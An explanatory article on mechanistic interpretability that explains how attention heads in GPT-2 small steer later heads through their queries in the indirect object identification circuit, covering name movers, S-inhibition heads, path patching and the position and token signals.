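# How attention heads steer later heads through their queries: name movers, copy suppression and positional pointers

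## How one attention head can steer another through its query

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Within each layer, small units called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internals. For transformers, much of that work involves explaining why a head attends to one earlier token and not another. Often the reason is that the output of a head in an earlier layer has changed the later head's query, the vector that determines which tokens the later head attends to.

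Much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so it is small enough for people to examine head by head. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and then keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Unless something cancels it, a vector that one component adds stays in the sum, where any later component can read it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have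 tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single head typically works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions. One head can therefore add a vector that a particular later head reads and most others do not.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum. Each token has its own unembedding direction in the residual stream, so a component that writes a vector along the direction for "Mary" raises the logit of "Mary".

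Two kinds of component write to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get three vectors: a query (what to look for), a key (what the position offers for matching) and a value (what the head moves from that position if it attends there). The attention score is the dot product of the query at one position with the key at another. The softmax turns the scores for the current position and all earlier ones into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position.

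These four matrices act in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into the QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices combine into the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. Running a model with the combined matrices would waste a great deal of computation, but they make the head much easier to reason about.

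### Splitting the attention score

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the position that asks and $x_j$ the stream at a position it might attend to. The attention score is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. This is a bilinear form: with $x_j$ held fixed the score is linear in $x_i$, and the other way round. But $x_i$ is itself a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier heads and MLPs at that position. If $c_{k,i}$ is what component $k$ wrote there, then

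$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_k c_{k,i}^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

and the score falls apart into one term for each earlier component. Each term is the amount by which that component, acting through the query, raised or lowered the later head's score for position $j$. Query composition is the case where the component is an earlier attention head, and it is this sum that makes query composition something one can measure.

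Several tracing methods are based on this identity. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses it to trace a prediction back through the model from a single run. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits both sides of the product, so each term pairs something at the query position with something at the key position.

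Two details of real models complicate the algebra. Transformers normalise the stream before each head reads it, partly by dividing it by a scale that depends on the whole vector. The split is exact only if that scale is held at its actual value, because removing one component slightly changes the scale for all the others. Many newer models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key transformations depend on the tokens' positions. In these models, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the score reflects positional information that is not in the residual stream.

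An earlier head can influence a later one in two other ways. In key composition it writes at the position that the later head might attend to, and so changes how well that position matches a query. In value composition it leaves the attention weights alone and changes the content that the later head carries across. The best-known use of key composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token that came just before it; the induction head then searches for positions carrying the mark of the current token, and so lands on whatever followed that token last time. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, key composition of this sort was the main business and they saw no significant query composition. (They later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram. The corrected version showed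 more composition than the first, chiefly induction heads drawing on a second early head.)

We can also look for composition in the weights alone, without running the model. If an earlier head copies something from position $m$ to position $i$, it writes $W_{OV}x_m$, scaled by its attention weight. Its term in the later head's score therefore contains the product $W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}$, where the first matrix comes from the earlier head and the second from the later one. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists this product alongside the corresponding ones for keys and values. Elhage and colleagues used the product's overall size, relative to the sizes of its two factors, to measure how much one head's query reads from another head's output. A large value means that the later head's query can read from the earlier head's output, but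 it doesn't show whether the earlier head writes anything there on a given prompt.

### A two-token example

Suppose a later head divides its attention between two names, Mary and John. We leave out the factor $\sqrt{d}$. Let the key at Mary be (1, 0), the key at John (0, 1), and the query (2, 2). Both names score 2, so the softmax gives each half of the attention. If an earlier head writes a vector that the query matrix turns into (0, −2), the query becomes (2, 0). Mary still scores 2 but John now scores 0, so the weight on Mary rises to $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 0.88.

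| Added to the query | Score, Mary | Score, John | Weight, Mary | Weight, John |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (−2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the earlier head writes a larger vector, but the attention weights don't change, because the vector lowers every score by the same amount and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. To change the weights, the vector has to align with something that is stronger at one key position than at the other. This could be the identity of the name or its place in the sentence.

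Real prompts also contain other tokens, which share the attention with the names. If the example includes a third position with a score of 0, the two names start with 0.47 of the attention each. Lowering both names' scores by 2 gives each of the three positions a third. The balance between Mary and John does not change, but the head now moves less of either name.

Chen and colleagues account for this property of the softmax when they measure how strongly one component affects a later head. They take the component's contributions to the scores through the keys and compute their standard deviation across positions, rather than their size. Kamath and colleagues warn, for the same reason, that listing the terms behind one score does not explain why a head attended where it did. Positions compete for attention, so the decisive term may be a negative one in the score of a position that received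 less of it.

### The indirect object identification task

The standard test bed for these questions is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to continue an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that is not repeated. GPT-2 small does this task well.

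Four labels recur in all the work on the task. IO is the indirect object, Mary, the name that appears once. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, John. END is the last token of the prompt, here "to", where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, using single-token names, places and objects and both orders of the names in the opening clause.

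Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the repeated name, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. Raising both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure detects heads that help the model tell Mary from John, but not heads that only make it expect a name.

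Since logits are linear in the final residual stream (apart from the last normalisation), the logit difference also splits by component. A head's contribution is the dot product of its output with one name's unembedding direction, minus the dot product with the other's. A related tool, the logit lens, comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens already have the highest logits. Both tools measure a vector's direct effect on the output, so they are not much help with a head that acts through another head's query. Such a head may determine which name the model predicts without writing anything along any name's unembedding direction.

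### Interventions

To find heads of that kind, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. The bluntest test for query composition subtracts the earlier head's output from the input to the later head's query, leaving its keys and values unchanged. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this in a toy model with two layers and one head in each, trained only on a symbolic version of the IOI task with six names. Cutting the query route lowered accuracy by about 100%, the value route by about 93% and the key route by about 27%. Guessing between the two names would score 50%, so the model did worse than chance without the second head's usual query. Some of that drop may be an artefact, since the subtraction gives the head a query unlike any that occurred in training. Adhikari also found that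 a one-layer model with two heads, where neither head can feed the other, solves the same task perfectly. The task therefore does not require query composition, and whether a model trained on ordinary text uses it has to be tested.

Subtracting a component's contribution sets it to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's usual output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies between them. They built the reference set from the same templates, replacing the IO name and the two mentions of the subject with three unrelated names, and averaged within each template so that the grammar stayed fixed. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves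 would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

Activation patching is more specific. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, replaces a component's output in one run with its output from the other, and recomputes everything downstream. If the answer changes, the component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as measuring the component's total effect. That effect includes every route from the component to the output, so it cannot show that one head acted on another head's query.

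Path patching isolates a single connection. It needs an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender (the earlier head) and a receiver (for query composition, the query input of a later head). Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, carry it out as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original output. MLPs and normalisation recompute as usual.
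3. Record the query that the receiver would compute in this altered run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing altered except the receiver's query, which takes the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, averaged over at least 200 or so pairs of prompts.

Freezing all the other heads makes this a test of one link, because the sender's changed output cannot reach the receiver through a third head. It can still pass through the MLPs in between, and Wang and colleagues count those routes as direct. If the logit difference falls, the sender was putting something into the receiver's query that the model needed. To test key or value composition, one records the receiver's key or value instead. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) accordingly describes patching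 to a head's query, key or value vectors.

Path patching takes more work than the additive split, but it can test whether a term in the attention score affects the task. A term can be large and make no difference. Chen and colleagues found that components in layer 0 received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the IOI puzzle. However, Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a patch, which hides part of its effect, and that the experimenter has to design the new prompts by hand. The design of these prompts determines what the test can detect. If the new prompt repeats a different name in the same position, a sender that carries only the position of the repeated name will write nearly the same vector in both runs, so it will appear to have no effect.

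## S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads perform the IOI task and how those heads depend on one another. They worked backwards from the logits. At each step they used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the components already identified, then checked where those heads attend and what they write. They took the patched-in activations from a version of the prompt with three unrelated names, which they also used for mean ablation. This version has no repeated name, so a head that responds to the repetition writes something different there, and patching in its output lowers the logit difference.

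The model almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one, but the right name's mean probability is only 49%, since other words could also follow. In one example from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that retraces the analysis quickly and less rigorously, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "the", "John" and "them" between 4% and 5% each.

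The notebook also describes two ways a transformer might predict Mary over the repeated name. It could copy both names to END and then delete the repeated one, most likely in an MLP. Or it could copy only Mary, because something keeps the copying heads from attending to the repeated name. Only the second way requires query composition. One can tell the two apart by looking at which components write the answer.

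### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads favour the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. These are the negative heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

From END, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO. The more they attend to a name, the further their output points along that name's unembedding direction (the correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples). This suggests that the heads copy names on IOI prompts. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits.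 These are the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. For all three heads, the name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name mover heads.

A name mover would copy John as readily as Mary, so the answer depends on where it attends. The TransformerLens notebook reaches the same conclusion using the logit lens at END. The model shows no ability to pick the right name before layer 7, and its performance jumps at the attention heads of layer 9. The MLPs directly contribute little to the logit difference, which counts against the idea that the model copies both names and deletes one.

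When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

### The heads that change the name movers' queries

An earlier head could affect a name mover's values, keys or query. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the OV test had already shown that name movers copy the name at the position they attend to.

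They set the keys aside without testing them experimentally, reasoning that the IO comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little that is specific to the task. In fact, the keys at IO and S1 can't contain any information about which name will be repeated, because the model computes the vector at each position only from that token and the ones before it. The vector at "Mary", for example, is the same whether the sentence goes on to repeat John or Mary. The key at S2 could contain this information, and the argument doesn't cover it. Setting the keys aside left the query at END, which the model computes after reading the whole sentence.

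Wang and colleagues then patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Patching four of these heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly reduced the logit difference. All four are in the two layers just before the first name movers. When the team patched all four into the queries at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the IO. The name movers' preference for Mary therefore depends on what these four heads add to their queries. The team called them S-inhibition heads.

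This experiment does not fully justify the word "inhibition". Attention weights depend on differences between scores, so the same shift would appear if the heads normally raised Mary's score and left John's alone. Part of the evidence for inhibition is that the four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention from END on S2, where the residual stream holds information about John. Wang and colleagues concluded from further patching that the heads' outputs encode both the name and the position to avoid.

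The choice of new prompt also limits what this search could find. When a sentence has three unrelated names, the model should still predict a name at END. A head that makes the name movers attend to names rather than to words like "store" or "drink" would therefore have much the same output in both runs, and the search would miss it.

To measure how much the S-inhibition heads contribute, Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads of their proposed circuit, replaced all others with their average outputs, and then removed all four S-inhibition heads as well. The logit difference was only 0.24.

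| S-inhibition heads left in the circuit | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.24 |
| 7.3 only | 0.43 |
| 8.6 only | 0.86 |
| 7.9 only | 0.92 |
| 8.10 only | 1.01 |

No single S-inhibition head comes close to producing the full effect, and 7.3 matters least. Because the effect is spread over several heads, each one is easy to miss. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that a fast attribution method, which estimates the importance of each connection separately, gives these heads low scores and drops some of them when it has to return a small circuit. The paper's hybrid framework uses the fast method only for a first round of pruning that keeps a larger circuit, and it kept all four heads.

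### Where the S-inhibition heads get their information

The S-inhibition heads write information about the position of S1 but attend mainly to S2. Some earlier head must have put that information at S2, and the S-inhibition heads would then carry it to END through value composition. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values separately, and found that the values mattered most.

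Four heads active at S2 had a significant effect through those values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, the earlier copy of the same token, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as induction heads do. Patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at that token identified two earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mostly to the previous token and copy information about S1 into the token after it.

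The heads show the same attention patterns outside the task. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. In the repeated half, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did.

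Induction heads are an odd thing to find in this circuit, because at the second "John" they would normally raise the score of "went", which doesn't help with the IOI task. One guess, from TransformerLens, is that the model already had induction heads for their main purpose, and training put them to a second use because they respond only when a token repeats. Wang and colleagues argue that in this circuit the heads' output points to the position of S1 instead of giving the token that followed it.

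Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from other prompts. When the names in those prompts were in different positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when the S-inhibition heads received the altered signal. When the prompts repeated a different name in the same positions, it was less than 8% as large. So the duplicate token and induction heads supply the positional information. Wang and colleagues did not work out what form it takes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later traced it to whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and" (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

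Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked time to check whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens and whether their OV matrices copy positional information. They also lacked time to confirm the induction heads' mechanism in the weights. The evidence for this part of the chain therefore comes from attention patterns and patching.

### The chain in one sentence

GPT-2's tokeniser splits "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into 14 tokens, including the comma. The table shows how the main heads act on this sentence, with token positions numbered from 1.

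| Position | Token | Heads | Attend to | What they add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | went | 2.2, 4.11 | John (4) | that John came just before |
| 10 | John (S2) | 0.1, 3.0 | John (4) | that John is a repeat, and where he first appeared |
| 10 | John (S2) | 5.5, 6.9 | went (5) | the same, found through the mark at "went" |
| 14 | to (END) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | John (10) | a signal against John and his first position |
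| 14 | to (END) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Mary (2) | Mary |

At positions 2 and 4, nothing yet favours Mary or John as the answer. The repetition first becomes detectable at position 10, the second "John", where a head only has to find an earlier token identical to the current one. It could in principle be detected at END instead, but TransformerLens' notebook explains why that would be hard. Attention takes a weighted average, so a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two Johns writes the same thing as a head that gives 0.6 to a single John, which makes it hard to count them.

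The S-inhibition heads then move the information from position 10 to position 14. They add their output to the vector at "to", and the name movers compute their queries from that vector. The name movers' scores for John fall relative to their score for Mary, so they attend mostly to position 2 and raise the logit of "Mary". Kissane and colleagues describe these last two links as value composition followed by query composition.

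TransformerLens' notebook tests the route with activation patching. It uses eight prompts in matched pairs that differ only at S2, such as "John gave the bag to" and "Mary gave the bag to" after the same opening clause, so the right answers within a pair are opposite. The notebook copies the residual stream from one prompt of a pair into the other, at one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, copying the vector at S2 restores almost the whole logit difference of the prompt it came from. The effect moves to END during layers 7 and 8, where the table places the S-inhibition heads. Copying at any other position has almost no effect.

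The notebook then patches a head's values and its attention pattern separately. For 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the values matter and the pattern hardly does, because these heads attend to S2 in both prompts but pick up different information there. For 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 and 9.9, the pattern matters and the values hardly do. The name mover, 9.9, changes the answer because it attends to a different place. The notebook uses only eight prompts, but its agreement with Wang and colleagues is still some evidence because the two sets of prompts differ in design. Each of the notebook's prompts has a repeated name, whereas theirs removed the repetition. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* also reports the same three rounds of path patching in another model, with the same kinds of heads at each stage.

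### What the analysis left open

Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not understand the effects of the MLPs and layer norms, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

Their circuit consists only of attention heads, since only heads move information between positions. They did measure the effect of knocking out MLPs. Knocking out the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP does little, but knocking out all the others together brings the logit difference to −1.1. One guess, from TransformerLens, is that the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, so that later layers read each token's identity from its output. This doesn't explain the collective effect of the other MLPs. That effect matters for the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers because, in path patching, the signal from 7.9 to 9.9, for instance, can still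 pass through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8. The experiment shows that the name movers' queries depend on 7.9, but not that they read its output unchanged.

GPT-2 applies a layer norm before each head and before the final unembedding. Wang and colleagues ignored the final layer norm when they measured how far a head's output points along a name's direction, so those dot products are not on the right scale. They also tried several approximations that included it, but these were complicated and gave similar plots.

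The most important gap in the account of query composition is why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, which they must do before they can change other heads' queries. Patching into their own queries had no significant effect. Patching into their keys at S2 identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns resemble those of duplicate token and induction heads but are more diffuse. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 had the opposite effect through these keys to their effect through the values. Wang and colleagues suggested that the three diffuse heads strengthen the positional signal, but this does not explain why an S-inhibition head at "to" attends to the second "John".

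*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows when this kind of attention develops by following the IOI task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. Early in training, these models do worse than chance. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model, which has as many heads as GPT-2 small, chose the right name only 32% of the time. Some of its heads already copied the repeated name, but head 8.9, which lowers that name's score in the finished model, put less than 1% of its attention from END on S2. That share was 85% at step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

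Dahiya and Blondin then put the final weights of head 8.9 into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its final value of 3.79. This suggests that much of the information the head needed was already in the residual stream before the head had learned to use it. However, the transplant replaced the head's output weights along with its query and key weights, so it does not isolate the effect of the head's attention.

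It is unclear whether head 8.9 is an S-inhibition head. It attends from END to S2 as S-inhibition heads do, but its output also points strongly against the repeated name's unembedding direction, so it lowers that name's logit directly. These two measurements don't show whether it also acts through the queries of later heads.

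## Whether the signal carries a name or a position

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John in two ways. The vector they write at END could identify the name, so that a name mover's query matches "John" less well at any position. Or it could identify a position, so that the query matches the second name in the sentence less well, whatever that name is. On an ordinary IOI prompt both would have the same effect, because John is the repeated name and is also in the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal, and built prompts in which the two would steer the name movers away from different names.

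### Six versions of the signal

Wang and colleagues started from prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", shortened here to "Mary and John … John", and changed them in three ways. First, they replaced the names with random ones, as in "Anna and Tom … Tom", so the S-inhibition heads write the original position but an unrelated name. Second, they swapped the IO and S1 to get "John and Mary … John", where John is still the repeated name but now comes first. Third, they replaced S2 with the IO to get "Mary and John … Mary", which inverts both signals. The remaining versions combine these changes. For example, swapping the IO and S1 and then replacing S2 gives "John and Mary … Mary", which keeps the original position but has the wrong name.

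They then used activation patching to put the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from one of these versions into a run on the original prompt. The results therefore include the effects of every route from these heads to the output, not only through the name movers' queries. Path patching would have left out the influence of earlier name movers and negative heads on later ones.

Wang and colleagues summarised the results with a simple formula:

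$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

Here $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the prompt.

| Prompt that supplies the signal | $S_{pos}$ | $S_{tok}$ | Measured | Fitted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
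| Anna and Tom … Tom | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| John and Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John and Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

Both signals affect the answer, but position affects it more. With a random name, the logit difference falls from 3.55 to 2.45, so the model still clearly prefers Mary. With the original name and the inverted position, it falls to −0.99, and the model prefers John. Inverting both gives −3.16, a preference for John almost as strong as the usual preference for Mary. The name movers then attend to S1 and copy John.

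### The additive fit

When both signals are original, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30. A random name removes the second term and leaves 2.31, while the wrong name subtracts it and leaves 1.32. Inverting the position changes the sign of the first term, which gives −1.32 with the original name, −2.31 with a random name and −3.30 with the wrong name. Wang and colleagues report that the formula's mean error is 7% of the baseline logit difference.

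All six measured values lie above the fitted ones, by 0.28 on average. Random errors would fall on both sides, so the formula probably lacks a small constant. Because the six versions are balanced, a least-squares fit with a constant keeps the same two coefficients and adds 0.28, which reduces the mean error from 0.28 to 0.10. The constant represents a preference for Mary that does not depend on what the S-inhibition heads write. Other heads may supply this preference, since they still process a prompt in which John is the repeated name. The constant is close to the 0.24 that remained when Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, although that experiment also averaged out every head outside the circuit.

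*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats the experiment on new prompts and obtains the fit 0.048 + 2.005 $S_{pos}$ + 0.768 $S_{tok}$. The constant is now almost zero, so its size probably depends on the choice of prompts. Position still has two to three times the weight of the name.

We would expect near-additive results if the heads wrote one vector for the name and another for the position, because the attention score is linear in the query and each vector would add its own term. But the softmax between the scores and the output does not preserve sums, so the six numbers aren't enough to prove that the signals are separate vectors. The additivity is also only approximate. Going from a random name to the wrong name lowers the logit difference by 0.68 with the original position and by 1.20 with the inverted one. Because the experiment patches all four heads together,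 it can't show whether each head carries both signals or some heads specialise.

### What "position" refers to

Swapping Mary and John in the opening clause changes four things: how far the name John is from the start of the text, how far it is from S2, whether it is the first or second name, and whether it comes before or after "and". The position signal could carry any of these.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the signal depends on absolute position by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with longer prefixes, which move all the names but keep S1 and S2 the same distance apart. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before patching, so the signal does not seem to depend on absolute position. They expected it to be mostly the relative position of S1 and S2. But a longer prefix also preserves the order of the names and their places around "and", so the signal could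 equally well carry either of those.

The duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal at S2 but very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads must therefore get most of the token signal from somewhere else, most likely from the vector at S2, which contains the embedding of "John".

Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the position signal contains. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and interpret each one by looking at the texts on which it is active. At S2, hundreds of features from the layer-5 attention output were active on at least one prompt. When Kissane and colleagues removed these features one at a time, only three of the removals lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2.

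All three features respond to repeated tokens. Two respond when the first mention came before "and", and these matter most on prompts like "John and Mary … John". The third responds when the first mention came after "and" and matters most on prompts like "Mary and John … John". The same three stood out when the team patched the path from each feature to the S-inhibition heads' values. Layers 3 and 6 contain similar features, and the one in layer 3 also responds to "or".

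*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) finds the same route in the weights by splitting weight matrices into components that each read one direction and write another. The method found a duplicate-name component in head 3.0 and an induction component in head 5.5, both of which provide input to the S-inhibition mechanism in head 8.6, without using labels from the IOI circuit. These connections help identify where the signal comes from, but they don't by themselves show whether it carries order of mention or side of the conjunction.

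Kissane and colleagues tested their interpretation with two experiments that did not use autoencoders. In the first, they changed the names and added filler text both at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". They then replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from the altered prompts. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the logit difference with those outputs set to zero. This is strong evidence that the signal does not encode the distance between S1 and S2.

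The first experiment also keeps the names in the same order, so it can't separate the effect of order from that of side. In the second, Kissane and colleagues changed only the word "and".

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
| --- | --- |
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

If the signal were "first name" or "second name", these replacements should have made little difference. They removed between a third and nearly three quarters of the effect, which fits a signal for side of the conjunction better than one for name order. However, some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as "When Mary including John went to the store", and heads that track order might do so less reliably in them.

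"Plus", which kept the most, is the replacement closest in meaning to "and", so the heads may respond to a range of words that join two items. Some of what survives may also come from other information in the patched outputs, such as the fact that a token is a repeat.

The standard IOI prompts can't show whether a position signal encodes a name's order or which side of "and" it is on. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so the first name always comes before it and the second always comes after. *MIB* defines position as first or second name, but its example prompt also joins the names, Nick and John, with "and". A list of three names would separate the two readings, because in "Tom, Mary and John" Mary is the second name but comes before "and".

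### How the two signals combine in the query

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, looked for the signals in the vectors themselves. They described each prompt by three attributes: the IO name, the S name and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged a head's activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall mean. On "Mary and John … John", the head's activation should then be close to

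$$\bar{a} + u_{IO=\text{Mary}} + u_{S=\text{John}} + u_{\text{IO first}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall mean and each $u$ is the vector for one attribute value.

To test this description, they edited activations by subtracting one vector and adding another, then compared the model's predictions with those it made when the whole activation came from a prompt with the same change. The two sets of predictions agreed more than 80% of the time throughout the circuit. This is weak evidence for edits to the S name, because the predictions often agreed without any edit.

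The same description splits a name mover's attention score into a term for each pair of query and key vectors. For name mover 10.0, most terms are close to zero. Among the exceptions, the S name in the query lowers the score at S1, and the position vectors affect the scores of both names. The S-inhibition heads add both the S name and the position to this query, so these terms show both signals affecting the name mover's attention score, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

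Makelov and colleagues also found that the IO name in 10.0's query lowers the score of the IO, which the account did not predict. The name comes from 9.6 and 9.9, which have already written "Mary" at END and whose own queries show no such effect. Head 10.0 therefore has a term against each name, and they conclude that it effectively relies on position to tell the names apart. The token signal still matters, because without it the only remaining name term would count against Mary.

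These vectors also allow a more direct test of additivity than the six logit differences. Makelov and colleagues fitted a richer description, with a separate vector for each combination of name and position, so that "John, first" and "John, second" could be unrelated. It reconstructed the activations in much the same way as the simpler description. Moving a name from one place to the other also tended to change its vector in a direction similar to the simpler description's position vector. Name and position therefore look like separate terms in a sum. But these prompts also join the names with "and", so the position vector could represent either the order of the names or which side of "and" each is on.

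Results from sparse autoencoders on the same queries are less clear. When Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on 10.0's queries, the autoencoders often had features for all 216 IO names, but never for more than 22 of the S names. Yet removing either the IO name or the S name information changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for S names are slightly shorter, and more S features appeared when the team shrank the IO vectors. An autoencoder can therefore miss the token signal even when the model uses it.

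The autoencoders also split position, which has only two values here, into ten or more features with no clear meaning, so the number of features is a poor guide to the number of signals. Kissane and colleagues' replacement experiments are stronger evidence about "and" than their feature descriptions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces instead of single features. Its tests on GPT-2 small change the S name and the position of S1 in separate prompts.

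Kissane and colleagues traced the position signal from the layer-5 features through the weights of S-inhibition head 8.6 and into the query of name mover 9.9. They couldn't read the signal directly from the S-inhibition heads' outputs because their autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of layers 7 and 8, where those heads are, too poorly. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of query-side and key-side features explained 62% of the variance in this path's contribution to 9.9's score for the second name in the sentence. The key-side features appear to respond to names that follow "and".

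These pairs lower the score of the second name, John, on "Mary and John … John", and raise the score of the second name, Mary, on "John and Mary … John". In the second case, the S-inhibition heads work partly by drawing attention to the right name, so "inhibition" describes only some of what they do. Both effects increase Mary's score relative to John's, and both can use the same mark on the key, "this name follows 'and'". Only the sign has to change with the position of the repeated name. A signal with two values could lie along a single direction, and later work steers it with one direction from a head's weights.

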